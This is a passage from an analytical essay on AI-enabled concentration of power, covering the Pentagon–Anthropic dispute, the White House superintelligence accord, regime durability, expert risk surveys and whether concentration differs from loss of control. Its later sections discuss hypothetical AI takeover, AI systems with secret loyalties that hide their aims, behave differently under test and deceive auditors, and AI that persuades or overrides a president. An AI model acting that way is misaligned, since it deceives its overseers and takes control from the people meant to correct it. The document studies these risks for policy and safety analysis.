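The Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic as a supplier while other parts of the government were coming to rely on it. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). In October Anthropic agreed to give civilian agencies a 40% discount. According to Anthropic's own figures, use by federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year (Business Today, 2026, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*).

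The department gained the most say from the dispute, at least until a rehearing, and the courts showed that they could limit its power. The public gained very little. A legislature should decide whether the military may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale, but a company and a department were settling the question through a contract. Harris and Cho write that Congress still has to weigh the wider balance between safety, security and investment. They also report a surge in public use of Claude, which suggests that some people sided with Anthropic, but customers can't set military rules through their choice of chatbot.

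### The White House accord

Anthropic's chief executive and five other technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September, four days after the appeals ruling. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, although their companies are among the five largest owners of AI compute.

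The accord's signatories kept most of the decisions for themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they will meet to agree standards and best practices but have no common auditor or single method of testing. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says the accord appears to have gone in the other direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing".

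On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. It is due to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. This lets the public give its views, but the officials don't have to act on them.

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, though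 nobody can fine it for missing them.

The controls mainly cover AI that behaves in ways its developers don't intend, such as by hacking into other systems, and AI that helps people with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. They don't directly cover obedient AI that helps concentrate control. An auditor might discover a hidden loyalty while checking a model's alignment, but the accord doesn't specifically require auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and the company hires the auditor. The accord also doesn't limit how a president may use AI against opponents.

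The companies gained the most say, because they write the standards and choose who checks them. The White House gained an informal role in setting the timetable. A law would have given Congress a say, but it could have taken years and failed in the Senate. The accord may still be better than no common commitments, and the signatories left open turning their promises into law later. For now, the auditors report to the companies' boards, and none of the dates announced in December is for publishing the auditors' findings.

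## How long it would last and how harmful it would be

Officials and executives who share control of AI today can still lose an election, fall out with one another or die. Premise 5 is that concentrated control built on advanced AI would survive such events and do great harm. Duration and harm need separate evidence, because how long a regime lasts doesn't determine how much harm it does.

### What has ended concentrated rule

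A regime usually survives when its dictator dies in office. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the dictator left in another way, such as through a coup or civil war. Good Authority reports that coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a dictator died in office, compared with 32% after other exits. Part of the gap comes from selection, because a ruler who dies in office probably had a firm grip on power already, but people living under a dictator still have little reason to expect his death to free them.

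This is true even of regimes built around one person. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *a very grim portrait* (2023) says that once such rulers have been in office for 20 years, death is the main way they leave, and their regimes survive it about 80% of the time. But a successor may want different things, as Caplan thought the heirs of Stalin and Mao did. Since most regimes already survive their founder's death, AI would change little by helping them do so, and much more by keeping the founder's aims in force.

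Splits among the powerful also threaten rulers, and AI could reduce that danger. It could replace the generals and officials who might desert. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that advanced AI might let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. Rival factions would have less reason to fight if each could enforce a deal to share power. The same technology could protect the public by letting a frightened elite promise redistribution that it couldn't later withdraw. Much would depend on whether ordinary people still had any leverage when the powerful made these deals.

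Revolts succeed when workers stop work or soldiers refuse to shoot, and full automation would make rulers less dependent on either group. Entrenchment can begin long before full automation. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across different kinds of regime and finds that the same choices can strengthen coercion and weaken accountability in all of them. These choices include merging large sets of personal data, relying too heavily on automation, and joining administrative systems to military ones. The systems did not have to be advanced or even accurate to have these effects. If one government merges personal records into a database to pay benefits, the next government will inherit it and may use it to find opponents.

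Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia. AI would completely remove the danger of being overthrown from abroad only if one state came to dominate all the others, which would require a lasting lead. It could reduce the danger sooner by making deterrence more credible, for example by letting a state commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliating would hurt it too. 80,000 Hours says that the first state to claim resources in space might be able to hold them indefinitely, but nobody knows whether they could be defended.

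Economic failure is a harder threat for a regime to remove. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the race for AI ties authoritarian states to cycles of boom and bust that no regime has been able to avoid. But a bust brings down a government mostly by producing angry crowds and unpaid soldiers, and some governments survive even then. North Korea's survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. A regime with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from a bust, as long as it could still afford to repair the machines.

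### Rule that outlives the ruler

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a regime might preserve its founder's aims by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Each new copy would start out identical to the last, whereas human officials grow old, change their minds and train successors with slightly different beliefs. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* compares having such AI enforce a constitution to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to decide what the US Constitution means.

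A ruler's successors are the main obstacle to using AI to make his control outlast him. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. If Stalin had left behind an AI that only gave advice, Khrushchev could have ignored it or had it retrained. To bind his successors, a ruler would have to give the AI control of something they needed, such as the army, and make sure that nobody could alter the AI. He would probably then be unable to alter it himself. A ruler suspicious enough to want such a system might not trust it with that much power.

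New circumstances would also cause problems for the regime. Even James Madison, if he were brought back to interpret the Fourth Amendment, would have to decide whether phone records count as a person's "papers". An AI that followed its founder's instructions literally would handle new cases badly, while one free to interpret them might reach conclusions the founder would have hated. The regime would also have to either keep its old model and risk being outperformed by foreign rivals' newer ones, or replace it and check the loyalty of each new model.

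The claim could therefore be true, but its conditions are hard to meet. AI would have to stay reliably loyal for generations, and a ruler would have to be willing to put it beyond anyone's control.

### How strong a claim permanence is

AI could make a regime last much longer without making it close to permanent. As an illustration, a regime might face five dangers, each with a 0.4% chance of ending it in any year. Its total risk would be about 2% a year, and its chance of lasting a century would be 0.98^100, or 13%. If AI removed four of these dangers, the chance of lasting a century would rise to 67%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only about 2%. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the total risk would have to fall below 0.07% a year.

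But concentrated control can outlast any particular regime. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz introduce data on 280 autocratic regimes and report that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. If half the collapses in the example led to another autocracy, the chance of a thousand years of autocracy would rise from 2% to about 14%. A group that overthrew an AI-run regime would also inherit its data centres and surveillance systems, and might prefer to keep them.

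*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. The technology crosses borders easily, autonomous systems may behave in ways their makers can't predict, secret police can't frighten machines into obedience, and mass unemployment would create many discontented citizens. The argument about fear is weak, because a government could retrain or delete a disobedient system. The argument about unpredictability is better, but if it is right, the regime might lose power to its machines rather than its citizens.

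Complex systems also fail, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that dependence on shared components can make separate services fail at the same time. If a regime's army, police and tax office all ran on one model, a single flaw could make all three fail at once. The regime could use several different models instead, but they might disagree, as human officials do.

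Forecasts that a regime will last have often been wrong. In January 1989 the East German leader Erich Honecker said the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years if the reasons for it remained. It opened ten months later, partly because border guards and local officials would not shoot, and AI might remove that kind of refusal. The poor record of such forecasts is a good reason to doubt claims that a regime will be permanent, but a much weaker reason to expect an automated regime to fall as quickly as East Germany's did.

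### The harms

80,000 Hours puts a fair amount of weight on the common-sense view that a handful of people should not decide everyone's future. It describes its more specific arguments about harm as more brittle.

The worst of these harms is atrocity. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Democracies usually keep small groups of extremists from doing this, because a government needs the support of a large part of the population. Without that check, the likelihood of atrocity depends heavily on who rules. People prepared to seize power may be crueller than most. Even a ruler who began with good intentions could do terrible things later, once other people's interests became inconvenient and ignoring them carried no penalty.

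Loss of political standing, by contrast, happens under any ruler whom nobody can overrule, even one as considerate as Pettit's kindly master. People who care only about welfare would see this loss just as a warning that welfare might fall, while those who think adults are entitled to a share in decisions about their own lives would consider it a serious wrong even if nobody suffers. 80,000 Hours adds that a small group would probably bring a narrower range of values and ways of life into the future.

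The third danger is moral error that nobody can correct. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes hypothetical AI systems trained in the 1960s, which would have learned prejudices that many people at the time saw nothing wrong with. If such systems had come to run the world, those prejudices might have lasted. People today presumably have moral blind spots too. Majorities also make moral mistakes. Democracies have kept slavery and segregation for generations, but opponents of both could organise, publish and eventually win. A ruler who cared about ethics might reflect more than voters do, but would draw on a much narrower range of experience.

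AI could also help fix errors in place without any ruler intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group whose members keep adjusting their beliefs to one another's. A matrix W records how much weight each member gives to every other member's reported belief, and its spectral radius, ρ(W), measures how strongly repeated exchanges amplify those reports. If ρ(W) is below 1, everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is above 1, at least one member's never does. Suppose n people each give weight λ₁ to what an AI reports, and the AI gives weight λ₂ to what each of them reports. Then

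ρ(W) = √(n λ₁ λ₂)

With 100 people, the group passes the threshold once both weights exceed 0.1, which is only modest trust. With a million people, weights just over 0.001 are enough. The result is less convincing as a forecast because it implies that almost any large society that shares an AI will get stuck on a false belief. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* acknowledges that other forces pull people away from lock-in, but leaves open how they interact with the feedback.

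### The case that it might turn out well

Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and most of the world's population already lacks free and fair elections. Many of them could be much better off under a rich and secure autocracy. If AI raised output per person a hundredfold, sharing 1% of it equally would give everyone today's average income, and a ruler would need very little goodwill to allow that.

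A secure ruler would also have less reason to be cruel. Autocrats censor newspapers and torture dissidents partly because they are afraid of losing power, and a ruler whom nobody could remove would not have that fear. The people in charge might even mean well, for example if they had taken control reluctantly to stop a race to build unsafe AI.

80,000 Hours finds these arguments plausible but not especially compelling. The argument from abundance is the strongest, because abundance would let a ruler be generous while giving up very little. The argument about repression has several problems. Security would remove some of a ruler's reasons to be kind as well as his reasons to be cruel. Fear of revolt, for example, seems to have led some oil-rich rulers to build welfare states. A secure ruler could also still be cruel out of spite or fanaticism. And before he became secure, he would have strong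 reason to crush opponents while they could still stop him.

None of the three arguments answers the concern that people would lose political standing or that moral errors might go uncorrected. They do show that premise 5 does not follow from concentration alone. Someone who judges outcomes mainly by material welfare could reasonably expect some versions of concentrated control to be better than the present.

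### Would AI rulers be worse?

Many people who work on AI safety have assumed that human control of advanced AI, even by a few people, would be better than control by the AI itself. Davidson (2025) leans towards the opposite view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he labels a rough research note.

Davidson's first premise is that AI systems will, on average, meet human moral standards better than people do. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, but developers reward models for being helpful and honest and can watch them far more closely than anyone can watch a person. He found the models of early 2025 kinder and more patient than most people.

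But the comparison is between an AI that has seized power and a person who has done so, and neither is typical. Davidson accepts that this makes AI look worse, because a takeover would mean that alignment had failed. The range of values an AI might have is also very wide, so the AI systems that seize power could be worse than the people who do, even if AI systems are better on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goodness of people's values follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while for AI systems the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 3. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the ones who do so would average about −2.4 among people and −3.6 among AI systems.

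Davidson replies that whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their aims are than on whether they respect laws and other people's freedom. Developers might give an AI decent aims but fail to make it accept correction, in which case a takeover would be only moderate evidence that its aims were bad. He also doubts that AI systems would want things that make no sense to humans.

Human usurpers could be just as strongly selected for harmful traits. Davidson expects them to be unusually self-obsessed and manipulative, and thinks people are more likely than AI to act out of sadism or revenge. He adds that an AI able to take over would be too competent to make some of the disastrous mistakes a human ruler might make, although a ruler who followed AI advice could also avoid those mistakes.

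His main caveat is that future models may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done, with much less training in kindness. An AI trained this way might spend the future on projects of little value to anyone.

Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, objected most strongly to the first premise. One argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its aims, because good behaviour is rewarded, so its kindness would not be evidence of what it wanted. Others thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but not if it is hard, because an AI that took over would then probably have bad values. Another cited models that learned the wrong goal, such as spotting rulers in medical images instead of tumours. This shows that training can produce unintended goals, but humans understand what a ruler is, so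 it is weaker evidence for truly alien aims.

Commenters also disagreed about extinction. One argued that human tyrants nearly always want other people around, if only to admire or fear them, while an AI might have no use for people. Another replied that past conquerors needed followers, but a tyrant with advanced AI could replace almost everyone with machines whose company he preferred.

In the exchange most relevant to premise 5, one commenter thought human takeovers would be much easier to recover from than AI takeovers, because a human ruler can die or have a change of heart. The reply was that such a ruler would ask his AI how to secure his power, and perhaps how to live forever. A human takeover is easier to recover from only if the ruler fails to entrench himself in the way premise 5 describes.

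Davidson's note makes it hard to assume that human control is safe just because it is human. It doesn't establish that AI takeover would be better, because his case depends on how well training has worked, and a takeover would mean that training had partly failed. His case also applies best to someone who seizes power. Officials or executives who gained control gradually and legally might have much more ordinary characters.

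### What experts expect by 2030

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or worldwide democratic collapse.

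Power centralisation came fourth for severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5, almost level with the three risks tied for first at 3.49:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
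| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

These figures assume that governments and companies do nothing new. With practical, affordable safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation at 11%. The figure for competitive dynamics fell further, to 7%, which suggests that they thought power centralisation was harder to fix. When asked to choose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% of the experts included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, by 26.8%.

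The 18% is not an estimate of how likely premise 5 is to be true, because the category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and an expert could count a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe even if nobody had gained lasting control. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are not proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Power centralisation was also one of the risks the experts disagreed about most. The study is good evidence that specialists rank the risk among the most serious, but a five-year forecast provides almost no evidence about whether such control would be permanent.

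### When correction fails

Sienicki and Sienicki argued in October 2026 that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power must explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. For disempowerment to be permanent, people must have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way of regaining it. This could happen while they remained numerous and prosperous.

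They therefore separate how much influence people have now from the probability that they will keep or regain it, since the two can differ greatly. South Korea's president tried to take control by force in 2024, but other institutions were still able to stop him. In the Apex AI story nobody uses force, yet every major source of information that might alert people to the problem runs through systems the executives control.

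Supporting premise 5 requires evidence about the second quantity, which is much harder to get. Researchers could check whether courts still overrule the government, whether opposition parties have AI that the government doesn't control, and whether anyone outside the ruling group could run essential services after a change of power. Waiting to see whether people recover their influence won't settle the matter because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

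## Whether it is a separate risk from loss of control

People can lose the ability to correct whoever governs them either because a few people control the AI systems that run everything or because nobody does. Someone with no say in either case might see little difference between them.

The chance of at least one of the two risks, concentration of control and loss of control, depends on how often they happen together. Suppose someone gives each a 10% chance. The chance of at least one is 20% if they never happen together, 15% if half the cases of each are also cases of the other, and 10% if they always happen together.

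Risks can be separate and still be connected. Fire and burglary are separate risks to a house, even though burglars sometimes start fires, because either can happen without the other and a good lock won't prevent an electrical fire.

### Four tests

Concentrated control and loss of control are separate to the extent that these questions have different answers for each:

1. Who ends up deciding? Under concentrated control, a small group of people decides. Under loss of control, AI systems decide and no person can correct them.
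2. What has to go wrong? Concentrated control requires institutions to fail, by letting a few people use AI in ways that nobody else can check. Loss of control requires the AI to fail, by pursuing something its controllers did not intend.
3. What evidence would reveal it? An investigator looking for concentrated control would read contracts, share registers and chains of command. One looking for loss of control would test the AI, for example to see whether it behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching.
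4. What would prevent it? Courts, elections and competition might prevent concentrated control, while better training and testing might prevent loss of control.

These answers describe clear cases. A table with two questions, about obedience and about how many people are in charge, shows where the clear cases fall:

| | Many people share control of the AI | A few people control the AI |
|---|---|---|
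| The AI does what its controllers intend | Ordinary politics and business with stronger tools, including crimes and wars | Concentrated control, if the rest can't contest or reverse what the few decide |
| The AI does something else | Accidents, or loss of control if nobody can correct the AI | Accidents, or loss of control if even the few can't correct the AI |

The columns show who is supposed to be in charge, because under loss of control nobody actually is. Loss of control appears in both columns because if no one can correct an AI, it doesn't matter how many people are trying. Small faults in an AI don't turn concentrated control into loss of control. For example, a regime whose surveillance software often picks out the wrong people still has concentrated control, as long as it can switch the software off.

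### Whose aims the AI serves

The basic argument for treating the risks separately is that even perfect alignment leaves open whose aims the AI serves. If a company sells one copy of a perfectly obedient AI to a parliament and an identical copy to a general planning a coup, both copies work as intended, and the danger comes entirely from who has the second one. If a hundred governments instead each buy a copy of an AI with a hidden aim of its own, they could all lose control at once, even though no small group controls the AI.

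Keep The Future Human, an essay opposed to building AI that could replace people in every role, applies this to the safeguards in commercial models, which developers train to refuse some requests, such as for help building a bomb. The essay argues that such refusals do nothing about the concentration of power, because power concentrates when people use the systems as intended. That is slightly overstated, since a model could refuse to help plan a coup, but it could hardly refuse the millions of ordinary sales and office tasks that might make its owner indispensable.

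The argument depends on what alignment means. Kulveit distinguishes two senses in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post criticising his work. In the weaker sense, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. In the stronger sense, it does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought harder. An AI that obeys a dictator could be aligned in the weaker sense but not the stronger, so anyone who uses the stronger sense will count concentrated control as a kind of misalignment.

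This mostly renames the problem. Someone would still have to decide what humanity wants, and a developer could still choose to build an AI that obeyed the developer instead. The weaker sense is more useful here because it separates whether the AI obeys from whom it obeys.

### Could anyone keep control of it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that worrying about who will control superhuman AI is misplaced, because nobody could control it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book argues that humanity would by default lose control of a superhuman AI if it built one. Developers can't choose exactly what an AI ends up pursuing when they train it, and people could not stop a far more capable system from pursuing something else. On this view, a president or company that won the race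 to build one would not rule the world, because it would die with everyone else.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the top right cell of the table is empty for superhuman AI, but their case is far from settled. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists three explicit premises in their book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. It adds that the book relies on implicit premises that are "barely argued at all". One is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligent AI without enabling it to develop and pursue long-term goals. If that premise is false, someone could own a system that answers questions far better than any human expert but has no plans of its own. This would give the owner an enormous advantage,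 so it would matter a great deal who the owner was. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds that the book's conclusion depends on unresolved questions.

The objection also applies to only part of the danger. Concentrated control requires AI that can do most of the work institutions need people for, and such AI may be much less capable than the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The digital surveillance that changed how Chinese counties governed was far from superhuman. A group might use AI to rule for years before anyone built a system the group couldn't control.

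Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people will build superhuman AI this century, and a 90% chance that they would lose control of it if they did. That makes the chance of losing control this way 45%. In the other 55% of cases, it still matters who controls AI. A ruler who believed Yudkowsky and Soares might be harder to remove, because he would have a good reason to ban any AI more capable than his own.

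Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, also said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if someone could control a superintelligence, the resulting concentration of power would be a concern separate from the existential risks he spends much of his time on. But he questioned whether it even makes sense to talk of controlling one.

### A shared chain of causes

In Davidson's outline of how AI might take over, people develop superhuman AI, the AI is misaligned and seeks power, and it seizes power for itself. His outline of an AI-enabled coup begins the same way, but a small group controls the AI, and it seizes power for the group.

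Someone could reasonably conclude that concentration of control and loss of control are a single risk, in which either a few people and institutions or AI itself could end up in control. In both cases, armies and ministries have come to depend, probably in a hurry and without enough checks, on AI that could overpower everyone else. Anyone worried about either outcome should therefore worry about the same developments.

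In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo links the risks even more closely. He imagines one to five companies, each running up to a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten minds would decide almost everything. Asked who would choose the values of those minds, he says at present nobody would, because nobody has solved the alignment problem. In his account, decisions become concentrated whether or not the AIs are aligned, and alignment determines whether any person directs those decisions.

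Davidson distinguishes AI-enabled coups from AI takeover. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, he tentatively ranks coups second in importance to takeover. But he thinks an extra person would do more good working on coups than on takeover, because far fewer people work on coups.

Two risks can share a cause and still need separate attention, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that armies and ministries come to depend on AI able to seize power. If they do, suppose there is a 30% chance that a small group uses it to take over and a 20% chance that the AI takes over for itself. The overall chances are then 6% and 4%. Halving the chance of dependence would halve both, to 3% and 2%. But a training method that halved only the AI's tendency to act for itself would cut the chance of an AI takeover to 2% and leave the chance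 of a takeover by a small group at 6%, or raise it if AI that would have taken over for itself now obeyed a plotter.

The outlines also leave out slower routes to concentrated control, such as a government's growing dependence on one supplier.

The middle steps also affect each other, since plotters who distrust their AI may hesitate to use it. Davidson finds this only somewhat reassuring, because many people worry most about AI that seems aligned but isn't, and a president might trust such an AI with a robot army.

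### Institutions that stop serving anyone

Gradual disempowerment is harder to place in the table because it could begin in the top left cell, with obedient AI that many people control. In *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people influence the economy, culture and the state through leverage and through deliberate choices such as voting and shopping. They expect AI to weaken both.

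Competition would speed this up. A firm that waited for human approval would lose business to one that didn't, and a ministry that ignored AI advice would make worse decisions than its rivals abroad. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions could eventually stop serving human interests altogether, including those of the people who nominally run them, even if every AI did what its institution wanted and nobody planned the outcome.

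The political theorist David Runciman gives reasons to take this last claim seriously in *The Handover* (2023). He argues that states and companies are artificial agents that people built long before computers. A state can borrow money, sign treaties and go to war, and it still owes the money after everyone who agreed to the loan has died. The people in charge change, and they often have to do what the institution requires. A chief executive who thinks her industry is automating too fast may keep automating anyway because the board would replace her if profits fell.

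In his comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit similarly says that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company is often more its servant than its master. He expects institutions' AI systems to serve the institution instead of that person. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from customs collectors of about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and how it was spent, but he now has almost no say over the taxes collected in his name.

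*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence this way, but doubts that everyone would. If people no longer earned wages, income would go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems earned money too, governments could tax it heavily. Dozens of people control the few leading states and AI companies. Aligned AI advisers could truthfully warn these people if they were about to lose everything, and the group would be small enough for its members to negotiate with each other. The likely result is therefore concentrated control. The post guesses that losing control this way, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

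Kulveit replies that ownership and taxes both depend on the state to enforce them. If the state stopped serving people, owning shares would not help them much. He adds that government AI must answer either to the state in general, which leaves no human with real power, or to a particular person such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. But the AI could instead answer to laws that a legislature can change and courts can interpret, as civil servants do now.

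The example of the king also supports Kulveit less than it seems to. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne, so, as another commenter points out, English kings did not lose power through a slow process that nobody noticed. Their power also went to other people, who had armies and could collect taxes, whereas Kulveit needs an example in which one group of people loses power and no other group gains it.

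An arms race comes closer. Both governments may spend far more than they want to because neither can safely stop alone, so each gets the weapons it ordered but not the result it wants. Still, governments have negotiated limits on weapons, and they might do the same for AI if only a few leaders had to agree. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a way they could fail. If there were about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, hundreds of people would have to agree. Companies might also find that customers and officials preferred AI that flattered them, and stop offering systems that told them unwelcome truths, which would leave leaders without reliable warning. The post describes this scenario as coherent and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

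Researchers disagree about how to classify gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as gradual loss of control and stresses that no single agent or event causes it. In the paper's example, AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to live. But that could happen while the AI's owners remained rich and fully in control, which would be concentrated control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because advances in AI need investment, electricity and working chip factories, all of which depend on institutions that the scenarios expect to decay or change beyond recognition.

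If Kulveit is right, disempowerment is a third outcome. It differs from concentrated control because nobody ends up making the decisions, and from loss of control as usually defined because the AI has disobeyed no one. Concentrated control and loss of control would still be separate risks, but avoiding both would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

### Is it just ordinary power?

Other critics think concentrated power is the real problem and runaway AI is mostly a distraction. Derek Levine writes in Asia Times that the most serious danger is the concentration of informational power in a few companies and states, along with AI systems that show each person a different version of reality. He opposes slowing AI down and wants more competition and openness instead.

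In *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, Malik (2024) argues that fear of AI helps the powerful. His main example is from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which an atomic war leads to an unelected world government. One of its characters, King Egbert, says that "the governed will show their consent by silence". Malik uses the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for insisting that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, beyond democratic pressure. He thinks OpenAI did this when it kept its models' workings private and said it was preventing misuse. In an early email to Elon Musk, the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had written that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Malik sees the harms of AI as social: surveillance, censorship, bias and new tools that help those in power to keep it.

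Malik identifies a real danger, because even a well-justified restriction, such as the one on Claude Mythos Preview, gives some organisations an advantage over everyone else. A useful check is whether people who warn about a technology also accept limits on themselves. A company that calls for outside inspectors who can stop its own work is acting quite differently from King Egbert. A company that asks only for secrecy, or chooses its own auditors, deserves more suspicion.

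But a warning can be true even if it benefits the people who give it. Whether AI could escape human control depends on what the systems can do. In March 2024, Malik judged that models such as Claude 3 had negligible understanding of the real world. By 2026, even an open-weight model could build working attacks on out-of-date browsers. This doesn't show that AI will escape control, but it makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

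Malik and Levine's claim that people worry about the wrong risk also assumes that concentrated control and loss of control are different risks, though their argument might seem to reject that distinction. Their disagreement with Davidson is over whether AI changes the old problem of unaccountable power. AI may mostly make familiar methods of surveillance and lobbying cheaper, but replacing the soldiers, officials and workers whom rulers have always needed would be a much larger change.

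### Cases on the border

Suppose a president follows an AI's advice but can't check it. If the AI faithfully pursues his aims, he has concentrated control and a very good adviser. If it pursues its own aims, he has lost control without knowing it. He gives the same orders in both cases, so neither he nor anyone watching him can tell from the orders alone whether he is still in control.

The president could try overruling the AI on matters where a mistake would do little harm. If the ministries' systems then did as he said, he would know that he could veto small decisions. But an AI with its own aims might give way on those and resist only on important ones. It might never need to resist if it could always persuade him. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people should sometimes let aligned AI make decisions because it would make better ones. That seems reasonable, but the president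 would first need to know that the AI was aligned, and he can't check that.

An AI that is secretly loyal to one executive is easier to classify. Like the council's systems in the Apex AI story, it is misaligned from its buyer's point of view but works perfectly from the executive's. The outcome is concentrated control because a person ends up deciding. Auditors might still find that the AI hides what it is doing and behaves differently under test, which are also warning signs of a misaligned AI.

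Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, suggested that this similarity might put executives off. An AI that can hide its loyalty to an executive from everyone else might also be hiding aims from the executive. Even if the executive was 95% confident that it wasn't, a one in 20 chance of handing the world to a misaligned AI is a large risk for someone who already has a comfortable life.

The AI's success at deceiving outsiders should make the executive more worried. Suppose he starts with a 5% suspicion that it has aims of its own. He trains it to hide its loyalty, and it passes every outside test. If an AI with hidden aims would do this 80% of the time, and one without them 40% of the time, his suspicion should rise to about 9.5%:

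0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 0.095

Davidson was not convinced that this would stop anyone. An AI might be able to deceive outside auditors only because the company had taught it to pass their tests. It might still fail the company's own, more sophisticated tests, which it had never practised. Deceiving the auditors would then reveal little about whether it could deceive the company. He also expected secret loyalties to become possible before AI could scheme without help, because a large team of AI systems could work out how to hide a loyalty, while a scheming AI would have to work out everything for itself. He accepted that worries about misalignment might make plotters hesitate, because they would probably want to spread their AI faster than they otherwise would.

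A secret loyalty should also leave evidence that accidental misalignment wouldn't, because someone has to order the training, write the data and keep colleagues quiet. Davidson notes that a company might struggle to delete all its records, and that someone with a better test could examine a stored copy of the model years later. An investigator who found a hidden aim would still need to find out whether a person had put it there.

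The third difficult case involves both risks in turn. A president stages a coup with AI that he wrongly believes is aligned, and the AI later replaces him. Davidson says such a president would be laying the groundwork for an AI takeover. Until the takeover, a small group might really decide everything. But if the AI could have removed the president at any time and kept him only because he was useful, for instance in dealing with foreign governments, he may never have had control.

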